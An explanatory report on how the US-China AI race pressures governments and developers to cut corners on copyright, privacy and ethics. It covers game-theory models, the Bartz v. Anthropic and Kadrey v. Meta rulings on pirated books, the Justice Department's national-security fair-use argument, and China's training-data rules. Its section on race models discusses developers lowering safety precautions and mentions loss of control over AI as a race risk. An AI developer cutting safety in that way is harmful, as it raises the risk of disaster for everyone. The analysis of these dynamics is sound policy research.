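# The AI race between states and the pressure to cut corners on intellectual property, data protection and ethics

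## The AI race and why it can reward cutting corners

The AI race is the competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to lead in developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). Companies do most of the development. They train AI models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, on very large collections of text, images and sound. Much of this data belongs to someone or describes someone, so laws on copyright, business secrets and privacy limit what companies may take and how they may use it. Some companies have also set their own ethical limits, for example on weapons or surveillance. Following these rules takes time and money, so a government or company that fears falling behind has a reason to cut corners, meaning to save time or money by breaking, weakening or not enforcing a protective rule.

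Rivalry between states can cause companies and governments to cut corners when they otherwise would not. It can also merely justify what they wanted to do anyway, for profit or because they generally dislike regulation. The two often occur together and are hard to tell apart from outside. The difference matters in practice because a truce between Washington and Beijing would change conduct caused by rivalry, but would only remove one argument for conduct that has other causes.

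### Who is racing, and for what

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), three senior officials write that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They argue that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", roughly the companies, chips, models and users taken together, will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compare the contest to the space race, but the comparison is loose because setting standards and growing richer have no finish line like a Moon landing. A government that suspends a rule for the sake of the race therefore has no obvious date on which to restore it.

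The nearest Chinese equivalent is a speech Xi Jinping gave on 25 April 2025 to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. The speech is reported in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), an account by the state news agency Xinhua that does not mention the United States. Xinhua reports Xi as saying that to "win superiority in the field of AI", China needs breakthroughs in basic theory, mastery of advanced chips and foundational software, and a computing system under its own control. Xi counted abundant data among the country's advantages and called for more sharing of it. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked officials to speed up work on AI laws and ethical criteria.

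Specialists read the speech differently. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China sees a competition it can win by putting AI to use across the economy, rather than a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at most intellectual tasks). Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw the speech as a direct response to American technology controls and the threat of falling behind: "game on for AI supremacy". If Loke is right, the two countries are competing for somewhat different things. Competing over adoption probably leaves more room for rules that make people willing to use the product than a race to build the most capable system, which rewards speed above nearly everything else.

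The rivalry has since become more explicit, at least in Washington. At a summit in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump said there that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes". Trump has also repeatedly warned that international governance of AI could hold the country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi's statement to a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Calls for sharing also suit China because it is trying to catch up.

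### The rules at stake

Copyright gives the creator of an original work the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy, distribute and adapt it. It protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts or ideas. Training an AI model raises a copyright question because the developer normally has to copy works before the model can learn from them. Every copyright system has exceptions. In the United States the main one is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Courts decide it case by case on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Other countries have a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. Some of these exceptions let a developer use a work unless its owner opts out.

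How a developer obtained its copy of a work can be a separate legal question from whether it may train on that work. A court could accept that training on a novel is lawful and still hold the developer liable for downloading it from a shadow library, a website that offers pirated copies of books and papers.

A trade secret is valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as a chip design or the method for training a model. The law protects it against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a rival who works out the same thing independently.

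Terms of service are the conditions a user accepts when using a website or online product. A news site may forbid automated copying, and an AI company may forbid customers from training a competing model on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. Breaking these terms is primarily a breach of contract, which can lead to a closed account or a civil claim. It is not necessarily a crime or copyright infringement.

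Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a photograph of a face, a record of someone's movements or a conversation with a chatbot. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for using it, even if the person has posted it in public. Copyright and data protection can apply to the same item. The photographer may own the copyright in a portrait found online, while the portrait is also personal data of the person in it, and permission from one does not cover the other's rights.

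### Three ways to cut a corner

A company that copies novels from a shadow library without permission breaks a rule. If parliament then creates an exception for that copying, it weakens the rule, and the next company to do it acts lawfully. If a regulator knows of the breach but drops the case, the rule remains law but goes unenforced. The novelist may be equally badly off in all three situations, but different parties are responsible. Companies do most of the rule-breaking, legislatures and ministries weaken the rules, and regulators and prosecutors decide what to enforce.

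The White House's Action Plan proposes steps of the last two kinds. It asks federal agencies to find, revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. It also orders a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, began under the previous administration, to ensure that none rests on a theory of liability that unduly burdens AI innovation. Where appropriate, the government is also to seek changes to the Commission's existing orders. Whether any of this amounts to cutting corners depends on what the rule in question protected, because some rules, such as those requiring paperwork that nobody reads, can be repealed without harming anyone.

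The plan's stated reason is that American companies must be free of red tape for the country to keep its lead in the race. But the plan bases its search for rules to repeal on a January 2025 executive order about deregulation in general. This suggests that the administration would have cut many of these rules even without Chinese competition, and that the rivalry is at least partly a justification. The language of racing may still have an effect of its own. Chatham House, a London policy institute, warned in April 2023 that a race-like posture could lead states to sidestep ethical principles altogether when an advantage seems urgent enough, though it gave no example of this having happened.

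### A game between two countries

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when rivalry would cause a government to relax its rules. Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose whether to keep or relax their protective rules, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. Country A's result comes first in each cell.

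| | B keeps its rules | B relaxes its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rules** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A relaxes its rules** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its rules, A gets 8 by relaxing its own and only 6 by keeping them. If B relaxes its rules, A gets 4 by doing the same and nothing by keeping its own. So A relaxes its rules whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 4 each, although both could have had 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When both relax their rules, neither gains a lead, and both lose something, perhaps public trust in AI or new books to train on.

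If the two governments have ignored part of the harm to authors and to people whose data companies take, and they now count that part as 3, a country's result falls by 3 wherever that country relaxes its rules.

| | B keeps its rules | B relaxes its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rules** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A relaxes its rules** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its rules, A now prefers to keep them too, because it gets 6 instead of 5. A prefers to relax its rules only if B does, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual relaxation are both stable, and which one results depends on what each side believes about the other. If p is the probability that B keeps its rules, A can expect 6p from keeping its own and 5p + (1 − p) from relaxing them. The two are equal at p = 1/2, so A should keep its rules if it thinks B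 is at least 50% likely to do the same. With a harm of 3.5, a probability of one quarter is enough. With a harm above 4, A should keep its rules whatever B does, and with a harm below 2, the prisoner's dilemma remains.

Much therefore depends on whose losses a government counts. Foreign authors and people abroad have no vote, and a government that ignores their losses is more likely to be in the situation shown in the first table.

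Researchers who apply these games to AI disagree about which one fits, partly because they have different dangers in mind. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. One of its scenarios involves two rival states and autonomous weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma because even the winner could face war, loss of control over the AI or the end of democracy. This reasoning does not apply to copyright or privacy, since a country can win with copied books and suffer none of these harms.

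Katzke and Futerman also rely on verification, meaning that each side can check what the other does. The three ways of cutting a corner differ in how easily a rival can check them. Any government can read a rival's new copyright statute, but it is much harder to find out what data the rival's companies trained on, or which investigations its regulators quietly dropped. Both tables also rest on the assumption that relaxing the rules alone brings a lead, which is a separate and disputed claim.

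### How much safety a racing team gives up

In the two-country game, each country can only keep or relax its safeguards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets competitors choose how far to relax them. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The number μ sets how much capability matters relative to safety. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

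The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because it gets s on average from its own project and s(1 − e) from a rival's. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. Against this stands the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Nobody wants to move further once gain and cost are equal, and that happens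 at

s = μ/(en)

whenever μ is below en. If μ is en or more, the teams take full precautions and s = 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 the model gives these results:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no capabilities | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | no capabilities | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | no capabilities | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | each other's capabilities | 67% |

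More teams make the race more dangerous, while halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger. In the last row, where both teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team always wins, but it has to cut its safety to the point where the weaker team no longer gains by undercutting it. Armstrong and colleagues show that this point is s = Δ/e, where Δ is the stronger team's lead in capability and e is the enmity between the teams, so a smaller lead means less safety. If the teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, they lie one third apart on average, so with e = 1 average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3.

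That result may not hold in a longer contest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment and respond to each other. In their model, secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because each firm has more to gain from breaking it when firms can hide new capabilities for a while. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so none can reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach.

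The formula takes no account of the teams' nationality. With e = 1 and μ = 1, four American companies racing each other face a 75% chance of disaster, and adding a Chinese team raises it to 80%. On these numbers, most of the pressure to cut corners comes from competition at home, even if the foreign rival is used to justify it. The rival would matter more if American companies, or their government, felt much more enmity towards it, but Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same e.

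The model is limited when applied to copyright and data protection because the only thing that holds its teams back is that a disaster is worth 0 to the team that causes it. Copying books or taking data mostly harms authors and the people whom the data describe. Without the winner's own risk, the term ε/n disappears, and any team with some enmity gains from every further cut in precautions until s reaches 0. Something outside the race then has to deter the teams, most obviously courts and fines. If a team faces a penalty in proportion to the precautions it drops, whether it wins or loses, it complies fully once the expected penalty for dropping all of them is at least e/μ. With e = 1 and μ = 1, that is as much as the whole prize, so if the authorities catch one offender in ten, the penalty has to be ten times the prize. This is an inference from the model and not a finding of the 2013 report,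 but it gives a reason to think that enforcement matters more for these rules than for safety rules that also protect the racer.

Newer work reaches similar conclusions. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms only race when the risk they share is low, may either race or show restraint when it is moderate, and only show restraint when it is high. They add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of society's losses. Harm that falls entirely on others is close to the low-risk case, because the firms bear none of it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines labs that share the danger but count only their own part of it. In its illustrative calculation, three competing labs pass through the critical period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Even that rule leaves out losses to anyone but the labs.

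Courts and fines are also limited by national borders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but hardly beyond the borders of a sovereign state. A court can fine a company for copying books, but no comparable authority can fine the United States or China for changing the law to make that copying legal.

### When competitors copy what works

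Later models replace the calculating teams with players who imitate whoever does well. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate a population of developers who follow safety procedures, ignore them to move faster at the risk of a setback, or start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. They consider a short race for a large prize in which unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast. When the risk of a setback is above about 78%, the danger alone is enough to make players follow safety procedures. Below about 33%, unsafe development spreads and leaves players better off on average. Between these values, unsafe development takes over even though all players would do better if everyone were safe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this middle zone and can do harm below it. Their measure of welfare covers only the developers, so it excludes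 people such as authors whose books a fast developer copied.

Real people behave somewhat like these players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe step and an unsafe one that took them 50% further but raised their own risk of a setback. The planned test failed to show that the maximum risk mattered, as participants chose the unsafe step about equally often at 60% and 90%. An analysis added afterwards found that they were more likely to choose it if their opponent had done so in the previous round. Participants who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this effect was weaker and depended on how the data were analysed. The participants were individuals playing for themselves, so the experiment is at most a hint about governments. But it suggests that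 a rival's corner-cutting, or the belief that a rival is cutting corners, can influence choices more than the size of the risk.

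## US copyright law and the argument from competition with China

OpenAI argues that the United States will lose the AI race if American companies cannot train on copyrighted works without permission, and the US government has taken up the argument. By the time OpenAI made this argument to the White House in March 2025, American developers had already copied millions of books. Records from two lawsuits in California show how Anthropic and Meta did this and what their employees wrote about it at the time. These records are some of the best evidence on whether competition with China caused the copying or was used later to justify it.

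### How Anthropic and Meta obtained books

Developers want books because they are long, coherent and usually well written. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in January 2021, and it began collecting books almost immediately. Judge William Alsup described how in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), his ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a case brought by three authors. That January or February, a cofounder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June he took at least five million copies from the shadow library Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. The company knew that these copies were pirated. It could have bought books from many places, but Alsup found that it preferred to avoid what its chief executive,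 Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic later grew wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, although it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic could therefore get books without piracy, but the shadow libraries were free and let it start about three years earlier.

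Meta, which develops the Llama models, first tried to license books. Judge Vince Chhabria describes the attempt in his ruling in Kadrey v. Meta, the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, but the talks went badly. Individual authors, not their publishers, generally held the right to license books for AI training, and no organisation sold those rights collectively. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one named a price.

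Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to test whether its contents were useful for training Llama, and planned to license those or similar works if they were. In spring 2023, after the matter reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the pirated copies instead. It abandoned the licensing effort once it confirmed that LibGen contained most of the works that certain publishers could offer. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries.

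### The four fair use factors in two rulings

Alsup, who has since retired, and Chhabria sat on the same court when they ruled on 23 and 25 June 2025. Both applied the Copyright Act's four factors to decide whether the copying was fair use.

When courts examine the purpose of a use, they mainly ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it creates something new with a different aim instead of replacing the original. Commercial use counts against the defendant, but less so when the use is highly transformative. The nature of the work also matters, because creative works such as novels have stronger protection than factual ones. The amount taken must be reasonable for the purpose, so copying an entire work can still be fair. To assess market effect, courts ask whether widespread copying of this kind would substitute for the original and reduce what its owner can earn. Judges weigh the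 four factors together rather than just counting them.

Alsup divided Anthropic's copying into different uses and judged each separately, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads together with the training they were made for. In the table, "for" means the factor favoured fair use.

| Factor | Anthropic trains its models | Anthropic scans books it bought | Anthropic keeps a library of pirated books | Meta downloads books and trains on them |
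|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | for | for | against | for |
| Nature of the work | against | against | against | against |
| Amount taken | for | for | against | for |
| Market effect | for | neutral | against | for, on the evidence presented |
| Result | fair use | fair use | not fair use | fair use |

Both judges considered training highly transformative. People read books for entertainment or education, whereas a language model learns statistical patterns from them and can then edit an email or translate a text. It also mattered that users could not read the authors' books through the models. The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given users an infringing passage, and neither side's expert in the Meta case could get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the books.

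The judges disagreed about competition from books written with AI. The authors told Alsup that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. He replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria called this comparison inapt, because a single person can use a language model to produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He wrote that this harm, which he called market dilution, probably wouldn't ruin Agatha Christie's sales but might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He expected authors to win many such cases by showing dilution, and thought that training without permission would be illegal in most circumstances. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued it offered no real evidence of dilution, and the ruling affects only those authors.

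They also disagreed about piracy. Alsup doubted that any company could justify taking from a pirate site a book that it could have bought. He did not need to rule on that question, because Anthropic had kept its pirated books as a permanent library, including copies it had decided never to train on. Chhabria held that a court must view a download in light of its ultimate purpose, so Meta's downloads were transformative because the training was. He left open whether Meta had also distributed pirated books. Meta had used torrenting, a form of file-sharing in which users' computers may upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it.

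Chhabria also rejected a domestic version of the argument about the race. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology. The companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from their products, he reasoned, and would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as much as they claimed. A company that loses on fair use often has to buy a licence, and must stop only if it is unwilling or unable to buy one.

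### What Anthropic paid

Alsup sent the claim over Anthropic's pirated library to trial. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $72 billion for the 482,460 works eventually at issue. The two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in August 2025. On 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, from the same court as Alsup, approved the deal in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

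The settlement provides about $3,000 per book before legal fees and costs, four times the usual minimum of $750. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the first of $300 million in October 2025 and the last due in September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes the sum as the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit and reports several appeals against the settlement.

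In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of these books. They can still sue over Claude's answers and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

The listed works amount to about 7% of the more than seven million copies that Anthropic downloaded. Duplicates explain part of the gap, but the settlement also covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Copyright exists without registration, and many authors, especially outside the United States, never register. The court refused requests from the Italian publishers Newton Compton and TEA, among others, for a longer list or a broader definition of who could claim. Authors whose books are not on the list keep their claims but receive nothing from the fund.

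Anthropic would have saved a great deal of money by buying second-hand books from the start. But the free copies gave it a large library two years before it released Claude in March 2023, and by June 2025 Claude was bringing in more than $1 billion a year. Meta took books from the same shadow library and won its case on training. Developers now know that a pirated library can cost $3,000 per book, but in 2022 they could reasonably have expected to pay little or nothing.

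### From company lobbying to government policy

In March 2025, while the White House was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked it to protect fair use for AI training. OpenAI argued that the AI race was effectively over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies lacked fair use. This argument depends on whether Chinese developers really have unrestricted access. Google made a similar request that month but gave a more ordinary business reason, that negotiations with data owners can be long and unpredictable.

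The Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, did not mention copyright, but President Trump raised it in his launch speech. He said that nobody could expect a successful AI programme to pay for every book and article it learned from, and that China was not doing so.

In October 2025, the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by large technology companies, urged Trump to have the Justice Department intervene in copyright class actions, as Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports. The group wanted the department to oppose the certification of large classes of plaintiffs and to argue against very high damages. A large class and the threat of very high damages had made Anthropic's position dangerous a few months earlier.

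In March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law, which include its view that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright. The administration encouraged Congress to consider making it easier for copyright owners to license their works collectively, but suggested that such a law should not address when or whether a developer needs a licence. Authors could then bargain collectively more easily, but developers could still argue in court that they owed nothing.

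### The Justice Department's national security argument

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in New York is handling the case together with suits by authors and other publishers. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the case. The government uses a statement of interest to give a court its position on a lawsuit between private parties. It can carry considerable weight but does not bind the judge.

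Over 20 pages, the department's lawyers argue that training language models on copyrighted texts is fair use. Their reasoning on national security runs as follows:

1. US policy is to sustain the country's global dominance in AI, for the sake of prosperity and national security.
2. AI is critical to national security because it can analyse intelligence, improve weapons and recommend targets on the battlefield.
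3. Foreign adversaries have similar goals.
4. Legal rules that make it significantly harder to develop AI in the United States therefore threaten national security and give an advantage to adversaries without such rules.
5. Having to pay for licences would at least hamper innovation. It would put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property law.
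6. The United States therefore has a strong interest in seeing the court reject the claim that training on copyrighted texts infringes copyright.

The department does not name China but almost certainly means it. Its argument is weakest where it treats a cost as a threat. Any cost that a rival does not bear is a disadvantage, but American companies also pay higher wages than many of their competitors, and that is not usually considered a danger to national security. The argument depends on how much licences would cost and how much they would slow development. The department expressly takes no position on whether licensing is feasible or whether it would be an existential threat to the industry. Meta once considered spending $100 million on licences, which is about 3% to 5% of the revenue it expected from generative AI in 2025.

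The department also argues that licence fees would leave only the largest technology companies able to train language models. That is a reasonable concern about domestic competition, but it fits poorly with the security argument. The largest companies are also the most likely to keep the United States ahead of China, and if they can afford licences, licence fees would not make the country lose its lead.

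None of the four factors mentions national security. The department raises it under market effect, where the Supreme Court has allowed judges to consider the public benefits of copying. Its lawyers write that language models can help security officials draw conclusions from facts in New York Times articles. Chhabria had taken a narrower view in the Meta case. He considered the most relevant benefits to be those that lead to new creative expression, so under his approach helping an intelligence analyst would carry little weight.

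Most of the document makes ordinary copyright arguments that don't depend on China. The lawyers want courts to judge training separately from what a model later produces, and they call Chhabria's theory of market dilution "deeply flawed". They point out that the novelist Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. They argue that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway money for everything she later published. Chhabria's answer to Alsup applies here too, because Didion could not flood the market with novels.

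The department also limits its support to the training stage. It does not argue that companies may take their copies from shadow libraries, which is the conduct Anthropic paid for. In a footnote, it adds that it does not claim the government authorised the copying or that the companies copied for the benefit of the United States. It refers there to a law that can make the government liable for infringement committed on its behalf, making clear that public money will not pay for copying it asks the court to permit in the national interest.

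### Disagreement within the government and from publishers

The Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, had reached a different view in May 2025. According to a law firm's comparison on Mondaq, the office said that whether AI training is fair use depends on the facts of each case. It thought that non-commercial research that does not let anyone reproduce the works might well be fair, but that training on pirated works to produce competing material was unlikely to be, especially where a developer could reasonably have bought a licence. The office observed that a voluntary market for licences was developing and suggested considering collective licensing if gaps remained.

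Shortly after the report came out, Trump tried to dismiss the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, who sued. An appeals court allowed her to stay in office during the case, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order. The timing suggests that the report played a part, but Trump had also dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, that same week, so there may have been other reasons. Justice Department lawyers later wrote that Perlmutter's understanding of market harm deserved no deference from the court.

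The department's intervention surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, according to sources quoted by Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios. Fischer and Flynn add that no career antitrust lawyers signed it, although they sign many such statements. The two offices would have been obvious ones to ask if the department had wanted to learn how much licences would hurt the United States in the race.

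The New York Times maintains that OpenAI and Microsoft took its work illegally and that their models' answers compete with its journalism. Fischer and Flynn report that publishers reject the idea that enforcing copyright would threaten American dominance in AI. Vivek Shah, chief executive of the publisher Ziff Davis, called the government's argument muddled because the government presents licensing as a burden but takes no position on whether licensing is feasible. Ziff Davis is also suing OpenAI and has an interest in the outcome, but Shah's criticism is accurate.

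The government may also have had motives unrelated to China. Fischer and Flynn see the filing as one of a series of interventions in favour of AI companies, friendly media owners and opponents of certain news outlets. The filing partly supports this reading. The lawyers complain that licence fees would be large subsidies for "old mainstream media companies" and praise an independent writer who used a language model to criticise the New York Times's reporting on data centres.

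### The courts and Congress in December 2026

The New York court has not yet decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use. Both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial were due by 4 September 2026, three days after the government's intervention. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, notes that market dilution is also central to two new lawsuits by publishers, against Meta in May 2026 and Google in July. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the court dismissed some of the newspaper's claims in August, and the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in October after OpenAI revealed that their lawyers had funded it. The Authors Alliance, a group that generally supports fair use, reported in November that the combined cases were still pending.

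Meanwhile, copyright owners have won a case in an appeals court. ROSS Intelligence had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing search tool. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled that this was not fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). The decision does not settle the dispute over chatbots, because the judges distinguished the search tool from generative AI. Alsup had made the same distinction when he considered the trial court's decision, because the tool found existing court opinions, as Westlaw does, whereas Claude writes new text.

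Congress has not settled the question either. Two bills introduced in July 2025 would give copyright owners more power. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without consent. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand records showing whether a developer trained AI on their works. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Hawley, a Republican, is a strong critic of China, so concern about the rivalry does not always lead politicians to want weaker copyright.

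### Why the companies copied

Anthropic downloaded its pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and Meta decided to train on LibGen in spring 2023. Their employees gave commercial reasons at the time. Anthropic wanted to avoid the "slog" of dealing with rights holders. One Meta employee wrote that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP", and the company turned to pirated copies when licences proved hard to obtain. Meta also expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Alsup concluded that Anthropic had offered no justification for its pirated library except its "pocketbook and convenience". The race that Chhabria described at the start of his ruling was between companies.

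These records are limited evidence of motive. They cover only two companies, and because fair use depends mainly on what a company did with the works, the lawyers had little reason to search for emails about China. But the public benefit of copying does count in a fair use case, so both companies had some reason to mention national security if they had been thinking about it. Meta did appeal to the public interest by suggesting that having to pay for training data would harm the public, but Chhabria rejected this, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

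OpenAI's choice of arguments also suggests that China serves mainly as a justification. When the company wanted help from the White House, it warned of losing the race. It does not mention China on the page where it explains its case against the New York Times to the public. Instead, it cites medical research, small businesses and local newsrooms, and accuses the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday".

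Competition with China may still have encouraged the copying indirectly, for example by making investors and officials more eager to fund American developers, but the two rulings contain no evidence of this. The government's motives are less clear. The administration has made dominance in AI a stated goal since January 2025, and it may sincerely believe that licence fees would endanger it. But it also wants less regulation in general and has its own quarrels with the press. If the US and China agreed to stop racing, Meta and Anthropic would still want the books, and the Justice Department would lose only a small part of the argument in its statement.

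## China's rules on training data

China already had a regulation requiring AI companies to respect copyright and personal data by March 2025, when OpenAI assumed in its warning to the White House that Chinese developers have unrestricted access to data. China has since added a detailed technical standard for checking datasets, and its copyright law has no general exception for training. If Chinese developers can still copy what they like, it must be because the authorities rarely enforce these rules or companies ignore them.

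### The Interim Measures of 2023

China's main regulation on chatbots and image generators is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August of that year. Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China must take their training data from lawful sources and must not infringe anyone's intellectual property. To train on personal data, they need the person's consent or another legal ground. Their models' output must uphold "core socialist values", so it may not, among other things, call for the overthrow of the state, promote separatism or spread false information.

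The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, had proposed a stricter version in April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The two texts differ in several ways that matter to developers:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Activities covered | research, development and public services | public services only |
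| Security assessment before launch | every public service | services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Copyright | training data must contain nothing that infringes | the company must not infringe others' rights |
| Accuracy of training data | the company must ensure it | the company must take effective steps to improve it |
| Fines set by the regulation itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) | none |

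The draft would have required every public AI service to have a security assessment before launch, in effect a licence. The final text limits this duty to services that can shape public opinion. Popular chatbots can easily do this, so the best-known services still need an assessment and must register their algorithms with the regulator. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final version more tolerant of immature services and more focused on encouraging innovation.

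The change in the copyright rule helps developers, though it looks small. Under the draft, a single pirated novel in the training data would have been a breach. Under the final text, a developer breaches the rule only if its use of the novel infringes copyright, and no Chinese statute settles whether it does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's commentary, describes the clause as most likely vague on purpose.

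### Checking a dataset against the national standard

Since 1 November 2025, developers have had a more precise guide, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Its GB/T code marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because it is meant to support the registration and testing of AI services. The AI developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside universities and state bodies.

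Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot on articles from a news website. Under the standard, it should proceed as follows:

1. Before collecting anything, it examines a random sample of the site's content. If more than 5% contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, it must leave the site alone. The standard lists 29 risks that count, from incitement to subvert the state to infringement of intellectual property.
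2. It checks whether the site forbids automated copying, for example through a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to programs that collect web pages. If so, it may not take the data. Otherwise it keeps a record of what it collected and where.
3. It samples the collected articles and uses none of them if more than 5% fail.
4. It filters the rest with keywords, classification models or manual checks.
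5. For the final assessment, people examine at least 4,000 random items of text, of which at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and there the pass mark is 98%.

Developers need a valid contract for any data they buy, and the seller's assurances about where it came from. They must follow the licences of open datasets and keep proof that users agreed to let their conversations be used for training.

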